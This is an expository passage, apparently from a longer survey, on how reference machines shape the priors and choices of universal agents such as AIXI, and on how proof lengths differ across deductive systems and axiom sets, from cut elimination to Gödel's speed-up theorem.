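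*Optimism* is another way to force exploration. An optimistic agent judges each action by the most favourable environment it has not yet ruled out, so the possibility of hell does not affect its choices while a better possibility remains. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2012 that such agents are asymptotically optimal for finite classes of environments. With all computable environments, however, some hypothesis always fits the data and predicts that an untried action or sequence of actions will lead to a reward of 1 forever. A purely optimistic agent would keep testing these predictions, which could get it out of a poor policy but also lead it into traps. A designer can avoid this by limiting the class of environments, but then has to choose which ones to include.

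### Training phases and natural machines

Another proposal from the discussion is a phase of pure learning, in which an operator overrides the agent's choices and makes it try different actions. One forced departure from π is enough to defeat the dogmatic prior as Leike and Hutter defined it. But the proposal fails against a slightly altered version, in which the environment behaves like ξ for the first million steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only after that. During those steps, no action can distinguish this environment from ξ, so training leaves its weight relative to ξ unchanged, and the agent starts to obey π when the operator hands over control.

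The proposer expected all universal priors to agree after a long enough training phase, but conceded that a ridiculous prior would need an extremely long one. A critic responded by describing an environment that looks exactly like our universe, except that blowing up the sun has wonderful results. No reasonable training phase would include that experiment, so the proposal still needs a way to tell good universal priors from bad ones.

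Several participants thought it would be enough to choose an ordinary programming language such as C++, without adding anything strange, and there is a reasonable argument for this. On an ordinary machine, the program for ν_π has to describe π and the punishment as well as the environment it copies. If this takes 50 more bits, ν_π starts with about 2^(−50) times the weight of the original environment, and following π never increases that ratio. Since rewards are at most 1, such a small weight could change the agent's choice only between actions of almost equal value.

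However, this argument covers only one policy and one punishment at a time. An ordinary prior also includes countless other hypotheses in which some untried action is disastrous or marvellous. These hypotheses may roughly cancel out, but Leike and Hutter do not prove this, and the participants who trusted ordinary languages admitted that they were relying on instinct. No reference machine can protect an agent from every environment, because for any AIXI there is a simple environment that punishes it forever for its first action.

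Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind both bad priors should count as unnatural, and they hope their results will guide the search for natural ones. Hutter's test, which limits compiler length, excludes the indifference prior for any long lifetime because its machine needs a prefix of m bits. The test does not exclude the dogmatic prior for a simple policy, because short compilers translate between that prior's machine and an ordinary one in both directions. It is therefore too weak where actions are concerned, even if everyone agrees on the machine to start from.

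### Unbounded utilities on any machine

Some results about universal agents hold for every reference machine. One is a theorem about *unbounded* utility functions, which have no upper limit or no lower limit. AIXI's expected value is always finite because its rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later ones count for less. An agent that wanted as many of something as possible, with no limit, would not have this guarantee.

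*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves the first version of the theorem that a computable utility function has well-defined expected values under a universal prior if and only if it is bounded. An unbounded function doesn't have them because a short program can produce an enormous number. A hypothesis with probability 2^(−30) that predicts 2^1000 units of utility contributes 2^970 units to the expected value. There is always another hypothesis that contributes at least 1, so the sum never converges.

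The proof defines B(n) as the largest output of any of the first n programs on some fixed input, ignoring programs that never halt. B grows so fast that, for every computable function f, B(n) > f(n) for infinitely many n. De Blanc then turns each program into a hypothesis about the environment. Under this hypothesis, the environment matches everything the agent has observed so far, runs the program, and then delivers at least as much utility as the number the program outputs.

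Let f(n) be an upper limit on 1/probability for the hypotheses built from the first n programs. A universal prior gives each hypothesis at least a certain probability that one can compute from its program, so f is computable. For infinitely many n, the best hypothesis among the first n therefore has

utility × probability ≥ B(n) × 1/f(n) > 1

A series with infinitely many terms larger than 1 in absolute value cannot converge. The argument requires only this computable lower bound on probabilities from the reference machine, and every universal machine provides one. Switching machines changes the order of the hypotheses and the size of the terms, but infinitely many terms are still larger than 1 in absolute value.

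*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that interact with an environment step by step. If a computable utility function of the agent's perceptions has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If the function also has no lower limit, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies in either case, and no amount of data helps, because some hypotheses that predict huge utility always fit the data.

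De Blanc considers several ways to avoid this problem. One could use a smaller set of hypotheses. One could also make utility depend on the world instead of on the agent's perceptions, in which case the theorem does not apply and whether expected utility is finite depends on the function. An uncomputable utility function can also work. For instance, the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence of perceptions is unbounded but has a finite expected value. The simplest option is a bounded function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to any continuous utility function, and if there are only finitely many possible percepts at each step, every continuous function of the whole sequence is bounded.

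### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI treats its own policy as outside the environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "Cartesian dualist" for this reason, and studies a variant that applies a universal prior to actions and percepts together. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of such *embedded* agents. Each hypothesis an embedded agent considers is a *universe* that specifies both its policy and its environment, so the agent has to predict its own actions.

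Let λ be the universe that combines policy π with environment ν. If the agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings were independent, the weight of λ would be the product of the weights of its two parts. Meulemans and colleagues measure the departure from independence by

S(λ) = log₂ ( w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ) ≈ K_U(π) + K_U(ν) − K_U(λ) + a constant

S provably has no upper limit, whatever the reference machine and the encoding of actions and percepts. The proof uses a policy and an environment built around the same complicated component. Suppose both rely on one table of 1,000 random bits. The policy and the environment each take roughly 1,000 bits to describe, but so does the universe that contains both, because the table only has to appear once. S is then about 1,000.

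On a machine with this table built in, the link between the policy and the environment would almost disappear. But a compiler constant is finite, so a policy and an environment that share a much longer table will still be strongly linked. The choice of machine affects which policies and environments are linked, and how strongly, but no choice makes an agent's beliefs about itself independent of its beliefs about the world.

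The agent therefore treats its own choices as evidence. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a program each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting if the other's choice is fixed, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An embedded agent expects its copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates.

The same kind of reasoning can make dogmatic beliefs worse. The agent in Leike and Hutter's example believes that departing from π will cause a disaster. An embedded agent can also treat its own departure from π as evidence that it was already in a low-reward universe. Meulemans and colleagues show that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response.

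They also apply the dogmatic construction to agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them all. For any fixed number of steps, some computable environment and reference machine prevent the agent from ever coming to act optimally, even by its own beliefs. The designers of Self-AIXI had conjectured that only exotic sets of hypotheses would cause this problem, but it occurs here with the standard set and an unusual reference machine. An agent that gradually plans further ahead, with ever smaller errors, eventually acts almost optimally by its own beliefs, although those beliefs may still be dogmatic.

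## Proof length across deductive systems with the same theorems

Changing the reference machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but proof lengths have no such limit, even between deductive systems that prove exactly the same theorems. Proof lengths differ only modestly between the systems logicians normally use. But dropping one rule, or choosing different axioms for the same theory, can turn a proof of a few pages into one with more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe.

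### Polynomial equivalence

Two deductive systems are *polynomially equivalent* if there is a polynomial p such that any theorem with an n-symbol proof in either has a proof of at most p(n) symbols in the other. Hilbert systems, natural deduction and the sequent calculus are all equivalent in this sense.

Translating a proof between two Hilbert systems with the same connectives lengthens it by at most a constant factor. Suppose one system has a rule that infers "A and B" from the lines A and B, while the other has only modus ponens and the axiom "if A, then if B, then A and B". Each use of the rule becomes one use of the axiom and two of modus ponens. In general, every rule of one system has a fixed derivation in the other, and the translation substitutes the proof's formulas into that derivation. Because there are finitely many rules, one constant bounds the growth for all of them.

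Proofs are harder to translate between systems with different connectives. A system without "if and only if" must express "A if and only if B" as "if A then B, and if B then A", which contains A and B twice each. With 30 such statements nested inside one another, the innermost formula appears about a billion times. Robert Reckhow showed in 1976 that a more careful translation keeps the growth in proof length polynomial.

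A line of the sequent calculus has the form A₁, …, A_m ⟶ B₁, …, B_n, and means that if all the A's are true, at least one of the B's is. The *cut rule* combines a line that has some formula on the right with a line that has the same formula on the left, and removes that formula. For example, it lets us infer ⟶ B from ⟶ A and A ⟶ B, which is essentially modus ponens. Gentzen gave translations between this calculus and a Hilbert system in 1935, and Elmar Eder later showed that these translations are polynomial. Natural deduction lets us assume A, derive B and conclude "if A then B". We can imitate this in a Hilbert system by putting "if A then" in front of every line of the derivation.

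A proof written as a list can be converted into a tree that is only polynomially larger. In a list, later steps can reuse a line any number of times, but in a tree each use needs its own derivation. If every line uses the previous one twice, copying the derivations turns a 30-line list into a tree with about a billion lines. In 1994 Krajíček found a way to avoid this growth, which Pudlák calls quite surprising. He replaced the i-th line with the conjunction of the first i lines. Each conjunction follows from the one before it, so nothing needs a second derivation.

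### Reversing the order of two theorems

Polynomially equivalent systems can differ in which of two theorems has the shorter proof. Suppose a tautology A is 20 symbols long and its shortest proof in a Hilbert system H has 1,000 symbols, while a tautology B is 50 symbols long and its shortest proof in H has 500. If we add A to H as an axiom, the shortest proof of A becomes a single line of 20 symbols. Every proof of B still has at least 50 symbols, because it ends with B itself, so A now has the shorter proof.

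The two systems are very close, because we can turn any proof in the new system into a proof in H by replacing the line A with its old derivation, which adds at most 980 symbols. The extra axiom shortens the proof of A, just as U_bad's built-in string shortened the description of s.

When the translations are only polynomial, a much larger difference in proof length is needed to guarantee that two theorems keep their order. Suppose that the length of a theorem's shortest proof in either system is at most the square of its length in the other, and that theorem A's shortest proof in the first system has 100 symbols. In the second system, A may need 10,000 symbols, while the shortest proof of theorem B may shrink to the square root of its length. B is therefore certain to still need the longer proof only if its shortest proof in the first system has more than 100⁴, or 100 million, symbols.

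Polynomial equivalence preserves the rough growth rate for an infinite family of theorems. If the shortest proofs in one system grow faster than every polynomial in the length of the theorem, so do the shortest proofs in the other. This is why proof complexity mostly studies families of theorems instead of single ones.

### Lines and symbols

Two systems can be polynomially equivalent when proof length is counted in symbols but differ greatly when it is counted in steps. *Substitution Frege* is a propositional Hilbert system that also lets us replace a variable by any formula throughout a line already proved. *Extension Frege* instead lets us introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a formula. Martin Dowd, and independently Krajíček and Pudlák, showed that the two are polynomially equivalent in symbols.

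Proving "p or not p" with 2ⁿ negation signs in front requires a number of steps that grows in proportion to 2ⁿ in extension Frege, but only about n steps in substitution Frege. Once a substitution Frege proof has a line stating that q implies q with 2ᵏ negations, "q with 2ᵏ negations" can be substituted for q in that line. Chaining the old line and the new one shows that q implies q with 2ᵏ⁺¹ negations, so a constant number of steps doubles the number of negations. For n = 20, the theorem has 1,048,576 negations, so its proof has over a million symbols in either system, but the substitution Frege proof takes only a few dozen steps.

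For first-order logic, Krajíček and Pudlák (1988), in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, asked how many symbols we may need to prove a theorem that has m symbols and a k-line proof. If the k-line proof doesn't use the cut rule, the number is at most exponential in k + m. With cuts, they had a computable bound, but it grew too fast for them to limit it by any fixed number of repeated exponentials. Ten years later, Pudlák still listed the existence of a better bound as an open problem. The difficulty lies in terms like SSS…0. The logical structure of the formulas need not be much deeper than k + m, but the size of the terms has no such simple bound.

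Buss showed in 1991 that, for one version of the sequent calculus, no algorithm can decide whether a given line has a proof with at most n steps. If we count symbols instead of steps, an algorithm can decide this by trying every proof with at most n symbols.

### Proofs without lemmas

Leitsch's *On proof mining by cut-elimination* describes removing cuts as eliminating lemmas. A proof with a cut first establishes a formula and then uses it, and that formula may not resemble the final theorem. Gentzen's main theorem is that every theorem of first-order logic has a cut-free proof, in which each formula is part of the theorem except for changes of terms.

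Eliminating cuts can make a proof enormously longer. Richard Statman published the first lower bound on this growth in 1978, and Orevkov's *Lower bounds for lengthening of proofs after cut-elimination* followed in 1979. Pudlák's version of the argument uses towers of exponentials, defined by T(0) = 0 and T(n+1) = 2^T(n), which gives 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, 2^65,536 and so on. Suppose that some property I holds of 0, and that it holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. The task is to prove that I holds of T(n), using a few basic laws of addition and powers of 2.

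A cut-free proof must contain the instance "if I(k), then I(k+1)" for every k below T(n). If the instance for some k were missing, we could interpret I(x) as "x is at most k". Everything the proof relies on would then be true, but I(T(n)) would be false. For n = 6, a cut-free proof therefore has more than 10^19,728 lines.

With lemmas, we can define a new property J:

J(x) means: for every z, if I(z), then I(z + 2^x)

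J holds of 0, because I holds of z + 1 whenever it holds of z. If J holds of x, it also holds of x + 1, because adding 2^x twice is the same as adding 2^(x+1). So J has the same two features as I. Taking z = 0 shows that J(x) implies I(2^x). We can build a third property from J in the same way, and continue for n rounds. The last property holds of 0, so the properties before it hold in turn of 1, 2, 4, 16 and so on, until we reach I, which holds of T(n). Each round uses the same short argument, and the length of the whole proof is polynomial in n.

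Earlier results showed that removing cuts from a proof can increase its length to a tower of exponentials with height proportional to d, where d is how deeply connectives and quantifiers are nested in the original proof's formulas. Buss (2012) improved this lower bound to a height of d minus a constant in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*.

According to Pudlák, the usual systems for first-order logic fall into two groups, those with cuts or something equivalent and those without. Methods based on Herbrand's theorem or on semantic tableaux belong to the second group. He finds it surprising that there are so few possibilities and asks whether a theorem could explain it. If there are only these two groups, the choice of rules matters little for proof length as long as the system allows lemmas.

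### The pigeonhole principle

A similar gap exists in propositional logic. *Resolution*, the basis of many automated theorem provers, works with *clauses*, which are lists of variables and negated variables joined by "or". From "C or p" and "D or not p" it infers "C or D". To prove a theorem, one starts from clauses that express its negation and derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction.

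The *pigeonhole principle* says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n. Let p_ij mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. The negation of the principle consists of one clause for each pigeon, saying that it has a hole, and one for each hole and pair of pigeons, saying that they don't both sit there. For 100 holes, there are 505,101 clauses. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to refute these clauses as n grows. Two years later, Buss found Frege proofs of polynomial size. These proofs use counting, which is possible because Frege formulas can express statements about the number of pigeons.

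A short proof made of clauses cannot use this counting argument. Fewer than n pigeons can always be matched to holes without a conflict, so we can treat a clause about only a few pigeons as if all the pigeons fitted. A proof made up entirely of such clauses never reaches a contradiction, so any proof must also contain clauses that involve many pigeons. But fixing a random part of the matching makes most of those larger clauses trivially true. A short proof would therefore lose all of them and still have to prove a smaller version of the principle, which also requires such clauses.

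Exponential lower bounds also hold for bounded-depth Frege proofs, in which every formula has at most some fixed depth. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) shows that the associative law for multiplication, written as a family of propositional formulas, is hard for resolution and for bounded-depth Frege systems. It builds on a lower bound by Johan Håstad that holds for any choice of rules, provided they are sound and have constant size.

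Extra rules can also shorten proofs of formulas that can be proved without them. In linear logic, a proof has to use each assumption exactly once. *Exponential Gaps Between Intuitionistic Linear Extended Frege Systems* (2026) compares an intuitionistic version of this logic with two extensions, one that allows unused assumptions and one that allows repeated use. Some formulas provable in all three logics have polynomial-size proofs in the extensions but require exponentially long proofs without the extra rule.

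### Two axiom sets for addition

Changing the axioms while keeping the rules and theorems can have a similar effect. Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, study *Presburger arithmetic*, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. They start from a few basic facts about addition and order, and complete them in two ways:

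- PrA adds induction for every formula in the language;
- PrA_alt adds, for each prime p, an axiom saying that every number leaves one of the remainders 0, 1, …, p − 1 when divided by p.

Both theories prove all true sentences about addition, so they have the same theorems. Neither was contrived for this comparison, since induction is the usual principle for natural numbers and the standard decision method for the theory requires the remainder axioms.

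The sentences that separate them say that every number x can be divided, with a remainder, by every positive number y up to 2^(2^n). The first problem is to express this without multiplication. Pakhomov and Daoud define formulas Mul_n(x, y, z), which mean that y is at most 2^(2^n) and x times y is z. Mul_0 covers y = 0, 1 and 2 directly. Each later formula breaks y into smaller numbers:

y = y₁ × y₂ + y₄, so x × y = (x × y₁) × y₂ + x × y₄

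Mul_3 covers all y up to 256. For example, 200 is 16 × 12 + 8, so to multiply x by 200, we can multiply x by 16, multiply the result by 12, and add 8x. None of these multipliers is above 16, so Mul_2 is enough to define this case of Mul_3.

The definition of Mul_n uses Mul_(n−1) four times. Written out in full, it would contain 4ⁿ copies of Mul_0, or about a million for n = 10. A technique of Robert Solovay's avoids this by using an equivalent definition in which Mul_(n−1) appears only once, so the formulas have polynomial length.

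In PrA, the proof is by induction on x. For x = 0, the quotient and remainder are both 0. Suppose x = a × y + b, where b is less than y. If b + 1 is less than y, then x + 1 = a × y + (b + 1). Otherwise b + 1 = y, and x + 1 = (a + 1) × y with remainder 0. The proof has the same structure for every n, with a different Mul_n inserted, so its length is polynomial in n.

PrA_alt has no such shortcut. For any prime p up to 2^(2^n), there is a number system that contains the natural numbers and also infinite numbers of the form aX + b, where b is any integer and a is a positive fraction whose denominator has only prime factors smaller than p. We can divide X by any smaller prime q, because X/q is in the system, but we cannot divide it by p, even with a remainder, because X/p is missing. The basic axioms and the remainder axioms for all smaller primes are true in this system, but the sentence about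 division is false. So no proof of that sentence can use those axioms alone.

There is always a prime between a number and its double, so one can choose p between 2^(2^n − 1) and 2^(2^n). Any proof in PrA_alt has to use the axiom for p or for a larger prime, and that axiom lists at least p possible remainders. A single axiom in the proof therefore has more than two billion symbols for n = 5 and more than 9 × 10^18 for n = 6.

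Counting steps doesn't hide this gap, even though an axiom counts as one line however long it is. If the denominators can have any prime factors except a prime q, the number system satisfies every remainder axiom except the one for q, but the sentence about division is false in that system. A proof must therefore use a separate axiom for every prime up to 2^(2^n), which means about 203 million axioms for n = 5.

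Pakhomov and Daoud also prove that any true sentence of length m has a proof in PrA_alt with at most 2^(2^(2^P(m))) symbols, where P is a polynomial. They get this bound by turning the decision method into a proof. The largest possible gap between the two theories is therefore between doubly and triply exponential. They find the same doubly exponential speed-up for the real numbers with addition and multiplication. There, the axioms that give shorter proofs guarantee a least upper bound for every bounded set definable in the language, while the others guarantee roots for polynomials of each odd degree. The sentences that show the speed-up concern the y-th root of 2, for y up to 2^(2^n).

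The usual deductive systems are polynomially equivalent, so these results do not depend on which one is used. In this case the axioms matter far more than the rules.

### Sets and classes

A *conservative extension* of a theory adds new vocabulary and axioms but proves no new theorems in the old language. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) is a conservative extension of ZF (here ZF includes the axiom of choice). It adds *classes*, collections that may be too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. GB and ZF prove the same sentences about sets, but Pudlák showed in 1986 that some of these sentences have vastly shorter proofs in GB.

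For each n, let N be a tower of n twos, which has 19,729 digits when n = 5. If ZF is consistent, it can prove that it has no proof of a contradiction with at most N symbols by going through all proofs up to that length. Pudlák proved that ZF cannot do much better, since every ZF proof of this statement needs at least N^ε symbols for some fixed ε greater than 0. GB can prove the same statement with a number of symbols proportional to n².

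The short proofs rely on a property I(x) that Solovay found. GB proves that I holds of 0, that if it holds of x it holds of x + 1, and that if it holds of x, no proof of a contradiction in ZF has x or fewer symbols. Ordinary induction would then show that I holds of all numbers, and so that ZF is consistent, but GB does not allow induction on I because the definition of I refers to all classes. The lemmas that shorten proofs in the sequent calculus also work here, and they let GB prove I(N) in a polynomial number of symbols.

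This speed-up is much greater than the one for Presburger arithmetic, but Solovay proved that it also has a limit. A GB proof with n symbols corresponds to a ZF proof whose length is at most an exponential tower of height proportional to √n. Gödel's speed-up, which comes from stronger axioms, has no computable limit. Pudlák cautions that, for strong theories, lower bounds exist only for artificial sentences like these. Nobody has shown that classes greatly shorten the proof of any theorem mathematicians wanted for its own sake.

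### Is there a best proof system?

Every universal machine is optimal for program length, up to a constant. Proof length might have a similar standard, at least for propositional logic. In the 1970s, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow defined a proof system as any polynomial-time computable function whose outputs are exactly the tautologies. An input counts as a proof of the corresponding output.

György Hajós's calculus, which builds graphs instead of deriving formulas, is polynomially equivalent to extended Frege under a suitable translation between graphs and formulas. It starts from a graph with four mutually connected points and can build every graph whose points cannot be coloured with three colours so that neighbours differ.

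A proof system is *optimal* if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. Krajíček and Pudlák asked in 1989 whether an optimal system exists. The construction behind universal machines does not directly provide one. In the analogous proof system, a proof would consist of a description of some system Q followed by a proof in Q. A universal machine can run any program, but a proof checker must rule out any Q that proves a non-tautology, and no algorithm can decide in general whether Q does. The checker could require a proof that Q is sound, but then the systems it accepts would depend on the theory used for that proof.

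Krajíček and Pudlák proved that an optimal propositional proof system exists if and only if there is a consistent theory T with finitely many axioms that meets the following condition. For every other such theory S, including those much stronger than T, T can prove in a number of symbols polynomial in n that no proof in S of at most n symbols derives a contradiction.

*Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (Egidy, 2026) reports that it is still open whether an optimal proof system exists, and that the conjectured answer is no. Proving that none exists would be very hard because it would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. Cook and Reckhow showed that NP = coNP exactly when some proof system has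 polynomial-size proofs of all tautologies. Such a system would be optimal, so if no optimal system exists, NP and coNP are different.

AI systems produced results on two related questions in the autumn of 2026, but not on this one. In October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time certain hard problems require, and published it with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that refuting this hypothesis would not establish that P equals NP. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as a long-recognised "warmup" for P ≠ NP. Go Check Yourself's status list of 5 December, *Complexity theory and proof complexity*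 (2026), still marks the questions linking proof length to P and NP as open.

*The SPARSE-Relativization Framework and Applications to Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) explains that an optimal system would simplify research, because lower bounds for that one system would be enough to separate NP from coNP. If no optimal system exists, then for every proof system, some other system's proofs of infinitely many tautologies are shorter by more than any polynomial. There might even be an algorithm that takes any proof system and produces a better one. Egidy shows that such algorithms exist for essentially all the sets known to lack an optimal system, but it is also unknown whether one exists for tautologies.

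## Gödel's speed-up: how stronger theories shorten proofs

The gap in proof length between two formalisms can be even larger when one proves theorems that the other does not. An example is the sentence G, "this sentence has no PA proof shorter than a googolplex symbols". A googolplex is 10^(10^100), so nobody could ever write out a proof that long, but G itself is short because the expression for the number is short.

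The language of arithmetic has no word for "this", so G relies on Gödel's *diagonal construction*. For any property of code numbers that the language of PA can express, it gives a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to the claim that S's own code number has the property.

G is true. Suppose it had a PA proof shorter than a googolplex symbols. PA can verify any particular proof, so it would also prove that G has such a proof, which is equivalent to ¬G. PA would then prove both G and ¬G, which is impossible because PA is consistent.

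PA also proves G, by brute force. Only finitely many strings have fewer than a googolplex symbols, and PA can verify that each one is not a proof of G. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 20^googolplex strings to check. There may be shorter proofs, but since G is true, every PA proof of it has at least a googolplex symbols.

PA + Con(PA) has a short proof of G, which formalizes the argument for G's truth. If G had a PA proof shorter than the limit, PA would be inconsistent. The axiom Con(PA) rules this out, so G follows. The length of this proof depends on the length of the expression for the limit, and hardly at all on the limit's size. PA can prove "if PA is consistent, then G" just as briefly, and lacks only the axiom that PA is consistent.

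Adding G itself as an axiom would shorten only a few proofs, just as adding 2 + 2 = 4 would. The single axiom Con(PA) shortens the proof of every sentence like G, whatever number it mentions, almost as much as adding that sentence itself would.

### Gödel's theorem of 1936

Gödel compared arithmetics of successive orders. The variables of first-order arithmetic, which is PA, stand for numbers. Second-order arithmetic also has variables for sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic has variables for sets of such sets, and so on. Each theory proves the consistency of the one before it. Write Z_i for arithmetic of order i. Gödel's theorem is that for every i and every computable function f, there is a sentence A, provable in Z_i, such that

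shortest proof of A in Z_i > f(shortest proof of A in Z_(i+1))

With f(n) = 2^n, for example, some theorem of PA has a second-order proof of length n, but every PA proof of it is longer than 2^n.

If length is measured in symbols, the speed-up theorem must be restricted to computable functions. Only finitely many sentences have a proof of at most n symbols in Z_(i+1). Take the shortest Z_i proof of each of these sentences that Z_i also proves, and let L(n) be the length of the longest such proof. L bounds the speed-up, but no computable function bounds L. A program can't calculate L(n) by searching for the Z_i proofs, because Z_(i+1) proves some sentences that Z_i does not, and a search for a Z_i proof of one of these would never end. When two theories prove the same sentences, as GB and ZF do for sentences about sets, every such search succeeds, so L is computable.

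Gödel announced the theorem without a proof, and how he meant to measure length is somewhat uncertain. Buss reads the 1936 paper as counting steps. Krajíček found the paper unclear on this point, but reports that the logician Georg Kreisel told him Gödel meant symbols.

The theorem took more work to prove for steps than for symbols. Andrzej Mostowski published a proof for symbols in 1952, and *Abbreviating proofs by adding new axioms* (Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, 1971) gave a more general one in two pages. Rohit Parikh proved the theorem for steps in first-order and second-order arithmetic in 1973 and later extended it to all orders, and Krajíček found another proof. These proofs for steps require a language in which the successor function is the only function symbol, so addition and multiplication must be expressed as relations such as "x + y = z". *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs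 I* (Buss, 1994) gave the first publicly known proof for the usual language, 58 years after Gödel's announcement.

### Any unprovable axiom is enough

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski showed that a theory can gain much shorter proofs without adding anything as powerful as a new order of sets. Let T be a theory and B a sentence such that T + ¬B is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence, whether T + ¬B proves it. Then no computable function bounds the length of the shortest proofs in T in terms of the length of the shortest proofs of the same sentences in T + B.

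Suppose that some computable, increasing function f did provide such a bound. The following procedure would then determine whether T + ¬B proves a given sentence A:

1. T + ¬B proves A exactly when T proves "B or A", so it is enough to find out whether T proves "B or A".
2. T + B proves "B or A" almost immediately, because B is an axiom and "B or A" follows from it. This takes at most n symbols, where n is a small multiple of the length of "B or A".
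3. If T proves "B or A" at all, it must therefore have a proof with at most f(n) symbols.
4. Calculate f(n) and try every proof up to that length.

This contradicts the assumption that T + ¬B is undecidable, so f cannot exist.

If T contains a modest amount of arithmetic, every consistent extension of T is undecidable. If T does not prove B, then T + ¬B is such an extension, so the result applies. If T does prove B, then adding B as an axiom shortens a proof by at most the length of B's proof in T. A new axiom therefore either shortens proofs by at most a fixed number of symbols or produces a speed-up with no computable bound.

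A large speed-up is no evidence that an axiom is true, because adding a false axiom can also produce one. ¬Con(PA) is false, but PA can neither prove nor refute it, so adding it to PA shortens the proofs of some theorems of PA by more than any computable function. These theorems have the form "PA is inconsistent, or A".

Pudlák calls these results "rather disturbing" for anyone who hopes to show that a particular theorem is hard to prove. If somebody showed that P ≠ NP has no feasible proof in ZF, that would explain why nobody had found one. But there might still be a short proof in ZF + Con(ZF), a theory most set theorists would accept just as readily. Pudlák suggests that it would be more reasonable to also study weak theories and find out which ones are adequate for which problems.

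### Consistency up to a given length

Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's argument shows that badly affected sentences exist but does not identify one. The statements that separated GB from ZF provide explicit examples. Let Con_T(n) be the sentence "no proof in T with at most n symbols derives a contradiction". If T is consistent, it proves Con_T(n) for each particular n, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that Con_T(x) holds for all x.

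If numbers were written in successor signs, Con_T(10^100) would trivially have no short proof, because the sentence would be too long. The results below therefore use binary notation, in which 10^100 has 333 digits.

Harvey Friedman proved in 1979, and Pudlák in 1986, that the lower bound of n^ε symbols for ZF also holds for other theories T. Buss outlines the proof, which adapts the argument for G. Let D be the sentence "D has no T-proof with at most n^δ symbols", where δ is a small positive number chosen later. Like G, D is true if T is consistent.

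T has a short proof of "if Con_T(n), then D", which goes as follows. Reasoning in T, suppose that D is false. Then T has a proof of D with at most n^δ symbols. Checking this proof within T gives a proof of ¬D that is at most polynomially longer, so it has at most about n^(δk) symbols for some constant k. Together, the two proofs give a contradiction with at most about n^δ + n^(δk) symbols. If δ is less than 1/k, this is less than n for large n, so Con_T(n) is false.

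Suppose Con_T(n) had a proof much shorter than n^δ symbols. Combining it with the short proof of "if Con_T(n), then D" would give a proof of D with at most n^δ symbols. But D is true, so it has no such proof. If verifying a proof of m symbols takes m^2 symbols, for instance, then k is 2 and δ can be just under 1/2, so a proof of Con_T(10^100) needs roughly 10^50 symbols.

The most obvious proof of Con_T(n) checks every string of up to n symbols, so its length is exponential in n. Pudlák found a proof of polynomial length. A theory of this kind can define truth for formulas whose connectives and quantifiers are nested to at most a given depth, though if it is consistent it can't define truth for all of its own formulas. Using the definition for depth n, T can prove, for x = 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n, that every formula in a proof of at most x symbols is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, no proof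 of at most n symbols ends with it. The method works for many familiar theories, including PA and ZF.

For theories with finitely many axioms, Pudlák reduced the upper bound to a constant times n. Any n-symbol proof of a contradiction can be turned into one whose formulas have depth about √n. Defining truth for formulas of depth d and proving its basic properties takes about d² symbols, which is about n when d is about √n. Pudlák also raised the lower bound to a constant times n/(log n)², for a deductive system that lets us name an object once we have proved that it exists.

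If Con(T) is an axiom, Con_T(n) follows by putting n in place of x in "for all x, Con_T(x)". The proof is only as long as it takes to write n a few times. For n = 10^100, ignoring constant factors, the limits are:

| Theory | Limit on the shortest proof of Con_T(n) | Symbols for n = 10^100 |
|---|---|---|
| T | at least n/(log₂ n)² | 9 × 10^94 |
| T | at most n | 10^100 |
| T + Con(T) | at most log₂ n | 332 |

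The same method works with f(n) in place of n, for any increasing computable function f that T can prove has a value for every input. T then needs at least f(n)^ε symbols, while T + Con(T) still needs only about log n. This speed-up is smaller than Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's, because some computable functions grow too fast for T to prove that they always have a value. It also requires the new theory to prove Con(T), but we know exactly which sentences have long proofs.

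PA can also prove briefly that a proof exists, even when that proof is enormous. According to Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Parikh described such gaps in 1971. For example, let A be the sentence Con_PA(googolplex). PA has a short proof of "PA proves A". If PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including A. If PA is consistent, it can prove A by checking every proof up to the limit. This short proof is not a shortcut to A, because by Löb's theorem PA proves "if A is provable, then A" only by way of A itself.

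A theory can also be inconsistent without having any contradiction that could be found in practice. Add ¬Con_PA(10^100) to PA. The new theory is inconsistent, but any contradiction in it can be turned into a PA proof of Con_PA(10^100) that is hardly longer, so every contradiction is very long. Parikh studied theories that add to PA a predicate F, for "feasible", with these axioms:

- F(0);
- if F(x), then F(x + 1);
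- not F(θ), where θ is some enormous number.

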